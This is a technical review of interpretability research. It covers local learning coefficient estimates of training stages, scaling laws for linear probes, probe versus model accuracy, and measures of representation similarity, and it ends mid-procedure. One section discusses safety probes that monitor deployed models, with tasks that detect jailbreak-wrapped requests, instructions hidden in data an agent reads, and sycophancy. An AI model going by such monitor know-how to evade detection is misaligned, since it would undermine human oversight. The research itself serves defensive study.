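Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by volume. Start from weights w* at a local minimum of the loss, and collect all the nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks toward zero, the volume of this set shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number, equal to 1 in the examples below. When m is 1, halving a small ε takes λ more bits of precision in the weights.

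| Excess loss | Low-loss set | LLC | Shrinkage when ε falls 16-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u² + v² | Disc of area πε | 1 | 16 times |
| (u + v)² | Strip of width √(2ε) | 1/2 | 4 times |
| u⁴ | Interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 2 times |

If the data determine all d parameters of a model and the excess loss is quadratic, the LLC is d/2, as in the first row. In the second row, u and v can change by opposite amounts without affecting the loss, so they count as one parameter. In the third, the loss is so flat near zero that the parameter counts half as much as an ordinary one. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. Steepness doesn't change the LLC, so u² and 100u² both have an LLC of 1/2. The factor of 100 changes only c.

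The theory also gives a reason to expect stages. A Bayesian learner with n examples roughly favors the region around the solution w* that minimizes n·L(w*) + λ·ln n. Suppose that solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A but an LLC 20 higher. With 10,000 examples, B's first term is 100 lower and its second term is 184 higher, so the learner prefers A. With 100,000 examples, the differences are 1,000 and 230, so it prefers B. The preference switches abruptly at about 20,000 examples, even though only the amount of data has changed. Training by gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this theory only as an analogy.

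### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights at random and record how much the loss rises on average:

λ ≈ nβ · (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

Here n is the number of examples, β is 1/ln n, and E is an average over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²). The first term in the exponent favors weights with low loss, and the second favors weights near w*, with γ setting how strongly.

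The one-parameter cases show why this works. If the excess loss is u^k with k even, and the spring is weak, the average of nβ·u^k over the samples is 1/k. That gives 1/2 for u² and 1/4 for u⁴, matching the volume definition.

The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step it moves the weights downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back toward w* and adds random noise. The researcher has to choose the step size (which also sets the size of the noise), γ, the batch size, the number of steps and how many early steps to discard. Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which theory gives the correct value. They also found that training an image network with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images, although most of the training losses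 had fallen to zero and so could not distinguish the models.

The definition applies only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training isn't one. Hoogland and colleagues used the estimator throughout training anyway, and reported stable estimates when γ was large enough.

### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a small language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and computed its slope against the logarithm of training time. They treated each plateau, where the slope came close to zero, as the boundary between two stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behavior and structure during each stage.

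| Stage | Steps | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | To use the positions of tokens and complete common phrases of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | To attend to the previous token, a step toward induction heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | To copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (induction heads) |
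| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing that the researchers identified |

The LLC fell during LM3, so by this measure the model became simpler while it was building a new mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest the cause may involve interaction between attention heads.

They found a clearer case of simplification in a second model, which had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it kept improving on typical problems but got worse on unusually large inputs, a decline that was not visible in its average performance. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero and the LLC fell sharply.

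Other random seeds gave similar stage boundaries, so the plateaus are unlikely to be noise in the estimator. The match between stages and skills is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose which skills to look for after dividing the run into stages, and a long stretch of training usually includes some notable change. They present the result as preliminary and leave it to future work to show that changes in the LLC cause changes in the model.

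### Single heads and single tokens

The LLC of a whole model can show when in training a change happens, but not where in the model. The weight-refined LLC measures a single attention head by varying that head's weights and holding all the others fixed.

The LLCs of individual heads don't add up to the LLC of the group. If the excess loss is (u + v)² and u and v belong to different heads, each head has an LLC of 1/2, but so does the pair, so the sum is too high. The sum is too low when two heads can each do the same job alone. The excess loss is then something like u²v², which stays at zero when either head changes by itself, so each head's LLC is zero although the pair's is 1/2.

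Susceptibilities connect a head to particular tokens. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, sample weights near the trained ones, vary one head C at a time, and compute

χ = −Cov(L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(w) − L(w))

where L is the average loss and ℓ is the loss on one token in its context. Suppose that the disturbances to a head that raise the average loss raise the loss on this token even more. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive χ suggests that the head works against it.

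They applied this to the same two-layer model, which has 16 heads, so each token gets a list of 16 numbers. They plotted tokens with similar lists close together. At step 900, the tokens showed little grouping by type. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that repeat an earlier pattern separated from the rest. The plots also showed a group of spaces and line breaks, which led the researchers to a structure that seems to count them and that had not been noticed before. Three more training runs gave very similar plots. This is good evidence that the method can find structure nobody was looking for. The researchers took their four snapshots at the ends of stages that earlier work had marked, so the study doesn't test whether the groups appear before the skill does.

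### Larger models and compression

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so estimates of it need another check. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used compression. If the data constrain few directions, it should be possible to store the weights coarsely without raising the loss much. The paper compressed Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at many checkpoints, using methods such as quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. Models with larger estimated LLCs tended to be harder to compress, and for quantization the relation was linear over much of training.

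This supports the view that estimates at this scale measure a real property of the weights. But complexity and loss both change during training, so two measurements can be correlated across checkpoints even if neither gives information about a particular skill. Researchers can also measure a model's compressibility directly.

### A test against a known circuit

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC curve to decide where to look for changes. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) instead identified a circuit in Pythia-1B by intervention first, then checked whether the geometry was consistent with it. Their paper shares no authors with the four earlier studies, all of which Daniel Murfet co-authored.

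The task was to close nested brackets of four types, such as "( [ ] )". The correct closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open, so the correct intermediate values are known exactly. The finished model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal there too. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

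Pythia-1B has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately. Ji and colleagues traced the skill to 26 of them by removing and restoring components. Some record which brackets are open, others look up the type needed, and a last group turns that into a prediction. Deleting the directions that store the open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

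They then measured the causal effect and Fisher trace of every component at all 154 checkpoints. The causal effect is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. The Fisher trace is, up to a constant, the sum of the loss's curvatures along each of the component's weights, so it is large when small changes to those weights change the predictions a lot.

For each component, they correlated the change in the Fisher trace between neighboring checkpoints with the change in causal effect, controlling for the loss, the scale of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. The median was 0.56 for the 26 circuit components and 0.49 for the other 118. These results are for the Fisher trace, not the LLC estimate.

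Much of the correlation is not specific to individual components. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal record with the median record of the whole model, the correlation was 0.50, and with the record of another component chosen at random it was 0.26. The Fisher trace therefore tracks when causal effects change across the model but gives little information about which components are changing. They also found that, on average, only 21% of the change in a component's Fisher trace came from its own weights, while 44% came from later parts of the network and 35% from earlier parts. A jump in one head's Fisher trace is therefore weak evidence that the head itself has learned anything.

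The two-head problem also appeared in a real model, where the eight heads in the first layer can compensate for one another. Removing all eight does far more damage than the sum of the separate removals. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces tracked the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also compared the LLC estimate itself with causal effect. The rank correlation across components was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, though they had only 177 brackets to score in ordinary text and had not identified the circuit there. When they changed the units in which they perturbed the weights, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. In theory the LLC doesn't depend on units, but the estimate does, so a forecaster would have to choose the units before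 seeing the results.

### Samples that leave the model behind

Ji and colleagues first object to how earlier work used the SGLD sampler. The estimate is meant to describe the loss near the trained weights, so they defined "near" by requiring that the samples roughly preserve the model's predictions and accuracy. They ran the sampler on five components and the full model at four checkpoints.

With the weak spring used in a first sweep of all the checkpoints, the typical weight moved by nearly five times its usual size. At the final checkpoint, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing evenly among all 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampled networks had lost almost everything the model had learned.

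This can turn the LLC into an inverted copy of the loss curve. If the sampled networks are about equally bad at every checkpoint, E[L(w)] is nearly constant, and the formula reduces to a constant minus nβ·L(w*). Across all 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimate correlated at 0.99 with the negative of the loss. The assumption of a constant E[L(w)] fits much less well after step 2,000, but over the whole run the estimate gave a forecaster little information beyond the loss curve.

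The standard settings with a much stronger spring did not solve the problem. None of the 48 sampling runs ended near the model. A true LLC cannot be negative, but at the smaller step size the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases. The sampler had in effect continued training on the small test batch and ended with a lower loss than it started with. Keeping the samples close enough required a spring so strong that the loss no longer affected where they went. Ji and colleagues therefore drew the samples differently and discarded those outside the region.

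The earlier studies came out before this objection but partly answer it. Hoogland and colleagues tuned γ until the estimates were stable, and their language model had only about 3 million parameters, so failures in a billion-parameter model don't show that their stages are wrong. But stable estimates could still come from samples too far from the model's weights, and checking the sampled models' predictions would settle this. The compression result would also be hard to explain if estimates at this scale were pure noise.

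Ji and colleagues' own data give some support to the distant samples. They trained a probe to read how far back the last open bracket is. The probe's accuracy rose over training along with the SGLD estimates for single components (correlation 0.46 after controls), while none of their measurements close to the weights tracked the probe's accuracy. Between neighboring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.02, so both rise over training but don't identify a shared point of change.

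### How much of the signal is curvature?

Their second objection is that, close to the trained weights, the estimate contains almost nothing beyond the Fisher information matrix, a much older measure of how sharply predictions respond to the weights. If the loss is quadratic, each direction with curvature μ adds

½ · sμ / (1 + sμ)

to the estimate, where s combines the sampling temperature with the allowed distance from the trained weights. A direction counts for nearly 1/2 if sμ is large and for almost nothing if it is small.

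A loss with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 in three directions has a true LLC of 1.5. The estimate rises with s, from 0.26 at s = 0.01 to 0.75 at 1, 1.24 at 100 and 1.49 at 10,000. Pythia-1B has millions of directions per component, and their curvatures are spread out without a gap. Ji and colleagues found that the estimate kept growing as they raised s, without levelling off. An LLC estimate for a component of this model is therefore meaningful only when compared with another made at the same settings.

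They also measured how far the loss departs from a quadratic. Close to the trained weights, the average loss agreed with the quadratic approximation to within 0.04%, and the correction to the large-s estimate was about 0.03%. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate and the Fisher trace ranked the components in almost exactly the same order (0.997).

At large s, the estimate is closer to a count of constrained directions, which is what the LLC is supposed to be. Changes in this count tracked changes in causal effect fairly well for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for the 26 inside it (0.09). This is because, as a circuit component becomes more important, its effect grows along directions that the data already constrain. The curvature rises but the count doesn't, just as 100u² has more curvature than u² but the same LLC.

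Hoogland and colleagues, by contrast, found that curvature statistics in their regression model did not show the clear stage boundaries that appeared in the LLC. Curvature also can't distinguish a direction in which the loss grows as u⁴ from one in which it doesn't change. The two findings concern very different networks, so both may be right. Computing the Fisher spectrum at every checkpoint of the two-layer language model, and marking its plateaus by the same rule, would show whether the LLC is needed to detect the stages.

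### Dating a stage and predicting one

All five studies described existing checkpoints, and none used the LLC to predict a stage before it happened. Hoogland and colleagues placed their boundaries at low points in the slope of a finished curve. They could confirm a low point only after the slope had risen again, by which time the next stage had begun. Ji and colleagues compared changes in geometry and in causal effect over the same interval. To show that geometry changes first, they would have needed to compare its change in one interval with the change in causal effect in the next.

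The theory doesn't provide a forecast either. In the example with solutions A and B, calculating the switch at 20,000 examples requires B's loss and LLC. While the network is still at A, nobody has found B, and the LLC at A describes only the weights around A.

A different measurement gave the earliest sign of the induction circuit in the two-layer model. During LM2, the heads that would later form the circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had the finished model.

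A forecaster could still treat each plateau as an alarm that something new is about to start. In the language model, this rule would have raised four alarms. Identified changes followed the first three, at steps 900, 6,500 and 8,500, but not the fourth, at step 17,000. The rule would also have raised four alarms in the regression model. That model got worse on unusual inputs after two of them, and no one found a change after the last. The forecaster could not have told from the alarms which kind of change to expect.

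## How does what a probe can read change as models grow?

Researchers choose in advance which property to test for with a linear probe, whereas a plateau in the LLC doesn't show what a model is about to learn. If probe accuracy improves in a regular pattern as models grow, a forecaster can predict the accuracy for a model that nobody has probed or even trained yet.

### A law for probe error

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five open families, using between 32 and a million labeled examples for each. They did this because developers use probes to monitor deployed models for misuse and must train a new one for each new model. Three of the six tasks were to judge whether a statement is true, whether an assistant is agreeing with a false claim, and whether content breaks a given policy. The other three were to detect a harmful request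 stated openly, one wrapped in text meant to get around a model's safeguards, and one hidden in data that an AI agent reads.

They had to build their own data because a classifier that looked only at words could separate the labels in many publicly available safety datasets (AUROC, defined below, of 0.70 to 1.00 on 14 of them). A probe could score well on those without using anything the model had worked out. In the new datasets, examples come in pairs that share every word except the ones that decide the label. In one pair, Bruce Darnell serves in the United States Army in the true statement and in the Marine Corps in the false one.

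The measure is probe error, E = 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. On truth judgement with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). The seven sizes lie close to a power law:

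E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. For the 72-billion model the formula gives about 0.058, close to the measured 0.056, though that model was one of the seven used to fit it. Each doubling of size lowers the error by about 14%.

E(N) is the lowest error that a model of a given size allows when labels are plentiful. With fewer labels the error is higher, and Wu and Wei add a term for the difference:

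E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N)

D is the number of labels and B is a fitted constant, 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. When D equals B/√N, the fraction is one half and the error is halfway between 0.5 and the probe's best possible error. For the 7-billion model with 10,000 labels, E(N) is 0.095 and the fraction is 0.11, which gives an error of 0.14. The real probe did somewhat worse, needing about 16,000 labels to reach 0.15.

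The label term implies that the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed about 8,200 labels to cover half the distance and the 72-billion-parameter model only 240, even though the probe grew from about 21,500 weights to 655,000. A classifier with more weights usually needs more examples, so the larger model's activations probably separate true statements from false ones more cleanly. The square root is an approximation; when Wu and Wei let the exponent vary, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across the five families.

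### One formula, different constants

The same two formulas fit truth judgement in all five families, but the constants differ greatly. The other four families are a later Qwen generation, Google's Gemma-4, Mistral's Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 from the research institute Ai2.

| Family | Sizes tested | Largest ÷ smallest | A | α | Growth in size that halves the error | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
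| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 25 times | 3,427 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.133 | 0.405 | 5.5 times | 404 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 8 times | 1,252 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 780 times | 1,449 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 54 times | 2,848 |

Some of these differences come from fitting too few model sizes. Wu and Wei refitted the size law to every run of neighboring Qwen2.5 models. With two sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and it settled only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. The slopes for Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 could therefore be the same as Qwen2.5's, but those for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are steeper than any Qwen2.5 run of similar range. A forecaster can't use one family's slope for another, and few developers release enough sizes to measure a slope properly.

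The constants also depend on the task. Within Qwen2.5, α ranges from 0.16 for policy violations to 0.41 for openly harmful requests and for agreement with false claims. The law fits policy violations least well. Wu and Wei suggest the cause is noise in the labels, which mix human votes with judgments by language models.

Post-training changes the constants again. Wu and Wei used a simpler probe for truth on the post-trained versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models. The laws fitted to base models overestimated the error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average, which is more than the total error of the 72-billion-parameter base model with a million labels. The slope was almost unchanged (0.30 against 0.27), so the base-model laws predicted the trend with size fairly well but the error of a released model poorly.

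### Predicting the next model

To test the laws as forecasts, Wu and Wei fitted them to the smallest models in a family, at least three of them, and predicted the next one up. Of their 72 predictions of the error with the most labels, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured value. Extending a straight line through the two largest models in the fit came that close 54% of the time.

An error of 0.02 can be larger than the change being predicted. By the fitted law, the error for truth falls by only 0.011 between the 32-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models, so a forecaster who predicted no change would pass. A stricter test counts a prediction as correct if it is within 25% of the measured error. The law was correct 72% of the time on this test too, compared with 49% for the assumption of no change.

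The size law beats the no-change forecast more clearly over longer extrapolations. Fitted only to Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, it predicted results for the 32-billion and 72-billion models within 0.02 in 68% of 22 cases, compared with 23% for the no-change forecast. The 95% interval for this 45-point gap is wide, from 9 to 77, because the 22 cases come from only 11 combinations of task and probe. Predictions across all the label counts were much worse, with 39% within 0.02. The size law therefore extrapolates usefully in the one model family where it could be tested over a wide range, and the label law does so less well.

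### Grammar, places and self-knowledge

Other properties also become easier to read in larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark, whose work Wu and Wei cite, compared versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that linear probes read places and dates better from the larger ones. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) covered 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Li and Kim built their probe in much the same way as Muckatira and colleagues' grammar feature. They fitted it to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 other sets of sentences, most of them built around a particular kind of grammatical error.

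The probe succeeded on 13.4% of test sets in the smallest model and 94.0% in the largest. Li and Kim counted a success when the probe beat one trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points, which is a low bar. In the five models with the strongest signals, accuracy in English averaged only about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe seems to track grammar and not just how likely a sentence is. When Li and Kim fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

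They also compared the probe with a behavioral test that checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The probe did up to 13 points worse than this test in small models and up to 7 points better in some large ones. Someone watching small models for the first signs of grammar would have seen them sooner in the outputs than with the probe, so the probe would not have given an early warning.

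Probe performance can level off as models grow, depending on how it is measured. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes to predict, before a model answers, whether it will recall a fact such as the director of a film. The AUROC on Pythia models was 0.55 at 70 million parameters, 0.84 at 1.4 billion, 0.86 at 6.9 billion and 0.85 at 12 billion. For Google's Gemma 2 it was 0.90 at both 2 and 9 billion. However, the margin by which the Pythia probes' accuracy exceeded a simple baseline grew from 3 points at 1.4 billion parameters to 12 points at 12 billion.

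The two measures disagree because baseline accuracy changed between models. Tamoyan and colleagues labeled each fact as known or forgotten according to the model's own predictions, so the mix of labels differed from model to model, which lowered baseline accuracy from 80% to 67%. Labels that describe the input, such as whether a statement is true, are the same for every model, which makes a law relating probe results to model size easier to interpret.

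### How the choice of probe changes the trend

A probe's accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the model. The choice of classifier often matters more in small models, which distorts the trend with size. Wu and Wei compared their main probe, which reads every layer and every token, with a simple one that reads the last token at a single layer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the main probe has about 100,000 weights and the simple one about 3,600. With a million labels, the main probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher on the smallest Qwen2.5 model but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest. Its error therefore fell more slowly with model size, with an α of 0.22 against 0.28 for the simple probe. Each slope describes one way of extracting the information, so neither is the true rate at which the models improve.

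A probe can also learn the task itself instead of finding what the model has learned. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) controlled for this by repeating their experiment on untrained networks. They trained four small transformers, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters excluding embeddings, and tested whether a linear layer could find the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?". They scored the results with F1, which measures overlap with the correct words on a scale from 0 to 100.

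| Transformer parameters | Untrained network, trained probe | Pre-trained network, trained probe | Whole network fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

On an untrained network, each probe got more than half the score it got on a pre-trained one. The probes also retrained the table that turns tokens into activations, which gave them more freedom than ordinary linear probes have. Wu and Wei ran no such control. Their matched pairs make it hard for a probe to use single words as cues, but it could still learn other patterns from a million labels.

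The simple probe read truth best from a layer 64% to 80% of the way through each Qwen2.5 model. Reading the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.018 in the 72-billion-parameter one. A study that reads only the last layer will therefore tend to understate how well probes work on small models and make the improvement with size look steeper. Li and Kim read only the last layer, so this may explain part of the rise from 13.4% to 94.0%.

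Too few labels can make a small model look as if it lacks a property. By the fitted law, a truth probe with 1,000 labels has an error of 0.44 on the 0.5-billion model, almost the same as guessing, and 0.18 on the 72-billion model. With a million labels, the errors are 0.17 and 0.06. A researcher with only 1,000 labels might conclude that the ability to tell true from false appears between the two sizes, although the information was readable in both.

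### When a probe is right and the model is wrong

None of Wu and Wei's measurements show whether the larger models told the truth more often. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured the accuracy of both a probe and the model's answers on the same problems. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, added distracting words, then asked for one name's task. They used the probe to predict which task was correct from the activations at the end of the prompt. With six tasks in the prompt, a random guess would be right 17% of the time.

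In Pythia models of 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, the accuracy of a probe at a fixed middle layer rose during training and ended between 65% and 71%. In the 160- and 410-million-parameter models, it stayed near 17%. These small models may never have stored the pairing of names and tasks, or may have stored it in a form that the probe needed more labels to find. OLMo-2 models of 1 and 13 billion parameters showed a similar rise, but the released materials lack the code that produced those results, so outsiders can't check how the layer was chosen. The 7-billion version, with only six checkpoints, showed no clear trend.

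In a separate analysis of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the probe's layer on separate data and compared the probe with the model's own answers at every public checkpoint. Probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's accuracy reached 61%. At the end of training, the probe identified the right task in 95% of the cases the model got wrong. But there was no clear sign that the probe improved first. The model's rise began an estimated 15% later in training steps, with an interval from 21% earlier to 63% later. The probe was already better than guessing at the first checkpoint, so they couldn't date the start of its rise.

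It is tempting to conclude that the model "knew" the answer and lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why this doesn't follow. Let Z be the correct answer, R the model's final activations, and S the list of scores that it gives to the possible answers. The model computes S from R, then picks the answer with the highest score. A computation can't add information about Z, so

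H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | output)

H is the uncertainty about Z that remains for an ideal reader who sees the quantity after the bar. The output is a single answer, so it carries less information than the full list of scores. A probe that beats the model's answers shows a gap between the first and last terms, but that gap may come entirely from the second step, where the scores are reduced to one answer.

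Their counterexample has two possible answers, 0 and 1, which are equally likely. The final activations contain the correct one exactly.

| Correct answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong half the time, and a probe on its activations gives the right answer every time the model is wrong. The scores also distinguish the two cases, because the score for 1 is −2 in one and −1 in the other. The uncertainty about the correct answer is 0 bits given the activations, 0 bits given the scores, and 1 bit given only the model's answer. The information is therefore lost only when the model picks the highest score. Better-calibrated scores would fix the model without any change to its activations.

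For a forecaster, the fair comparison for a probe is therefore a classifier trained on the answer scores, which are outputs and often much easier to obtain than activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained both kinds on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Late in training, they found no advantage for the activations on 193 problems that the model got wrong. The difference in loss was −0.007 in favor of the scores, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162. Early in training, the score classifier did clearly better on the problems the model got wrong.

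This test was too small to show that the two are equivalent. It used one model seed, one wording for the test prompts and 20 training examples for each of 25 possible answers. Both classifiers also did badly, so comparing them reveals little about where the information is. On the late errors, the classifier that used activations was right 14% of the time and the one that used scores 18%, compared with 95% for the probe in the other analysis. That probe read a chosen layer instead of the last, so the layer, the new wording or the shortage of examples could explain the drop.

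### What would connect readability to ability

Wu and Wei's fitted laws forecast how well a particular classifier, trained on a given number of labels, will separate two kinds of text using a larger model's internals. Forecasting an ability would also require a relation between the classifier's performance and the rate at which models succeed on the same problems, and that relation would have to hold for models that weren't used to fit it.

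Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations of the 1.4-billion-parameter model toward the answer that the probe had read, then ran the remaining layers. At the end of training, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. At step 8,000, it corrected only 56 of 298 errors and slightly lowered overall accuracy because it also made some correct answers wrong. Pushing toward the true answer corrected 239 of those 298 errors, so the later layers could already respond to the right signal. The saved results don't show how much of the later improvement came from a better probe and how much from a more responsive model.

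Post-training gives another test, because it can bring out information that a base model holds but doesn't use. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model, the probe was 79% accurate, while the model answered 206 of 400 problems correctly (about 52%). After the first stage of post-training, the model answered 342 correctly. The probe was more accurate than the model before this large gain, but this is a single case, and probe accuracy also rose, to 95%. In a related 7-billion-parameter model further trained with rewards for working code, accuracy on a harder version of the task fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe showed no clear trend.

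In the small networks that Griffiths and Musolesi trained, the probe's score rose by 8 points from the smallest network to the largest, while the score after full fine-tuning rose by 21. The probe ranked the networks correctly, but it understated how well they could score after fine-tuning, and did so more as the networks grew. A forecaster would also have to model that growing gap.

Even a reliable relation between probe error and model size might add nothing to a forecast based on size. If probe error followed E(N) exactly within a family, it would give the same information as the parameter count, which behavioral forecasts already use. Any new information has to come from models that deviate from E(N). In the Qwen2.5 family, the truth probe did worse than E(N) predicts on the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. If those two also answer fewer factual questions correctly than their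 size suggests, probe error contains information that parameter count doesn't. Wu and Wei did not run that comparison, though the models are public and it would take little effort.

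## Can internal measurements be compared between different models?

Tracking a trend across models requires a quantity that means the same thing in each of them, as loss does. Raw activations can't be compared directly, because the 300th number in one network's residual stream has no counterpart in another's, and larger networks usually have more activations. Probe error is easier to compare, but its scaling constants differ between model families. A more general approach is to give two models the same inputs and check whether their representations of those inputs are arranged similarly, for example whether both place sentences about football close together and far from sentences about tax.

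### Two measures of similarity

Suppose that two models read the same n sentences. X is a table of the first model's activations, with a row for each sentence and a column for each dimension, after subtracting each column's average. Y is the same table for the second model. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change it. It is high when pairs of sentences with a large dot product in one model also have a large one in the other, so it depends on every pair of sentences, near or far.

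Nearest-neighbor overlap uses only the closest sentences:

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of k sentences closest to sentence i in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for model B. If k is 10 and the two sets share 3 sentences on average, the overlap is 0.3. The overlap depends only on which sentences are in each set, not on how far they are from sentence i.

### Why wider models look more alike

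Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA gives unrelated models a positive score, and that the score grows with the models' width (the number of dimensions, p). Take two tables of independent random numbers with variance 1. Each of the p² entries of XᵀY/(n−1) is an average of random products, so it is small but not zero, and its expected square is 1/(n−1). The squares add up to p²/(n−1). For normally distributed numbers, the expected value of ‖XᵀX/(n−1)‖² is p(n+p)/(n−1), and Y has the same. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

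chance CKA ≈ p / (n + p)

Gröger and colleagues give only the order of magnitude, p/n, so the exact fraction and the figures below are new calculations, not published results. The last column is for models that share a real signal, where the same calculation gives (p + n·c)/(n + p) if the true CKA is c.

| Width of both models | Score with 1,000 inputs, unrelated models | Score with 1,000 inputs, true CKA of 0.25 |
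| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Measured similarity would rise from 0.58 in the narrow models to 0.85 in the wide ones even though the true similarity stayed the same. Getting the chance score below 0.05 at width 4,096 would take about 78,000 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so they usually inflate the score less than random numbers do. For neighbor overlap, the chance score is k/(n−1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbors and n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbors and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.01.

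Depth adds a second distortion. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often measure the similarity of every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 80-layer models have 6,400, and the highest of 6,400 scores tends to be higher by chance alone. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so both distortions can create a false trend with scale.

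### The Platonic hypothesis and its correction

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. Much of their evidence came from giving images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better the language model was at predicting text, the more the two models agreed on which image–caption pairs were similar to one another. If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster could use today's strongest models as a preview of how later ones will represent the same inputs.

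Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with a correction for chance, which they call null calibration:

1. Compute the similarity score s on the real pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's inputs, so that each caption faces a random image, and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, real and shuffled, and find the threshold τ that at most 5% of them exceed.
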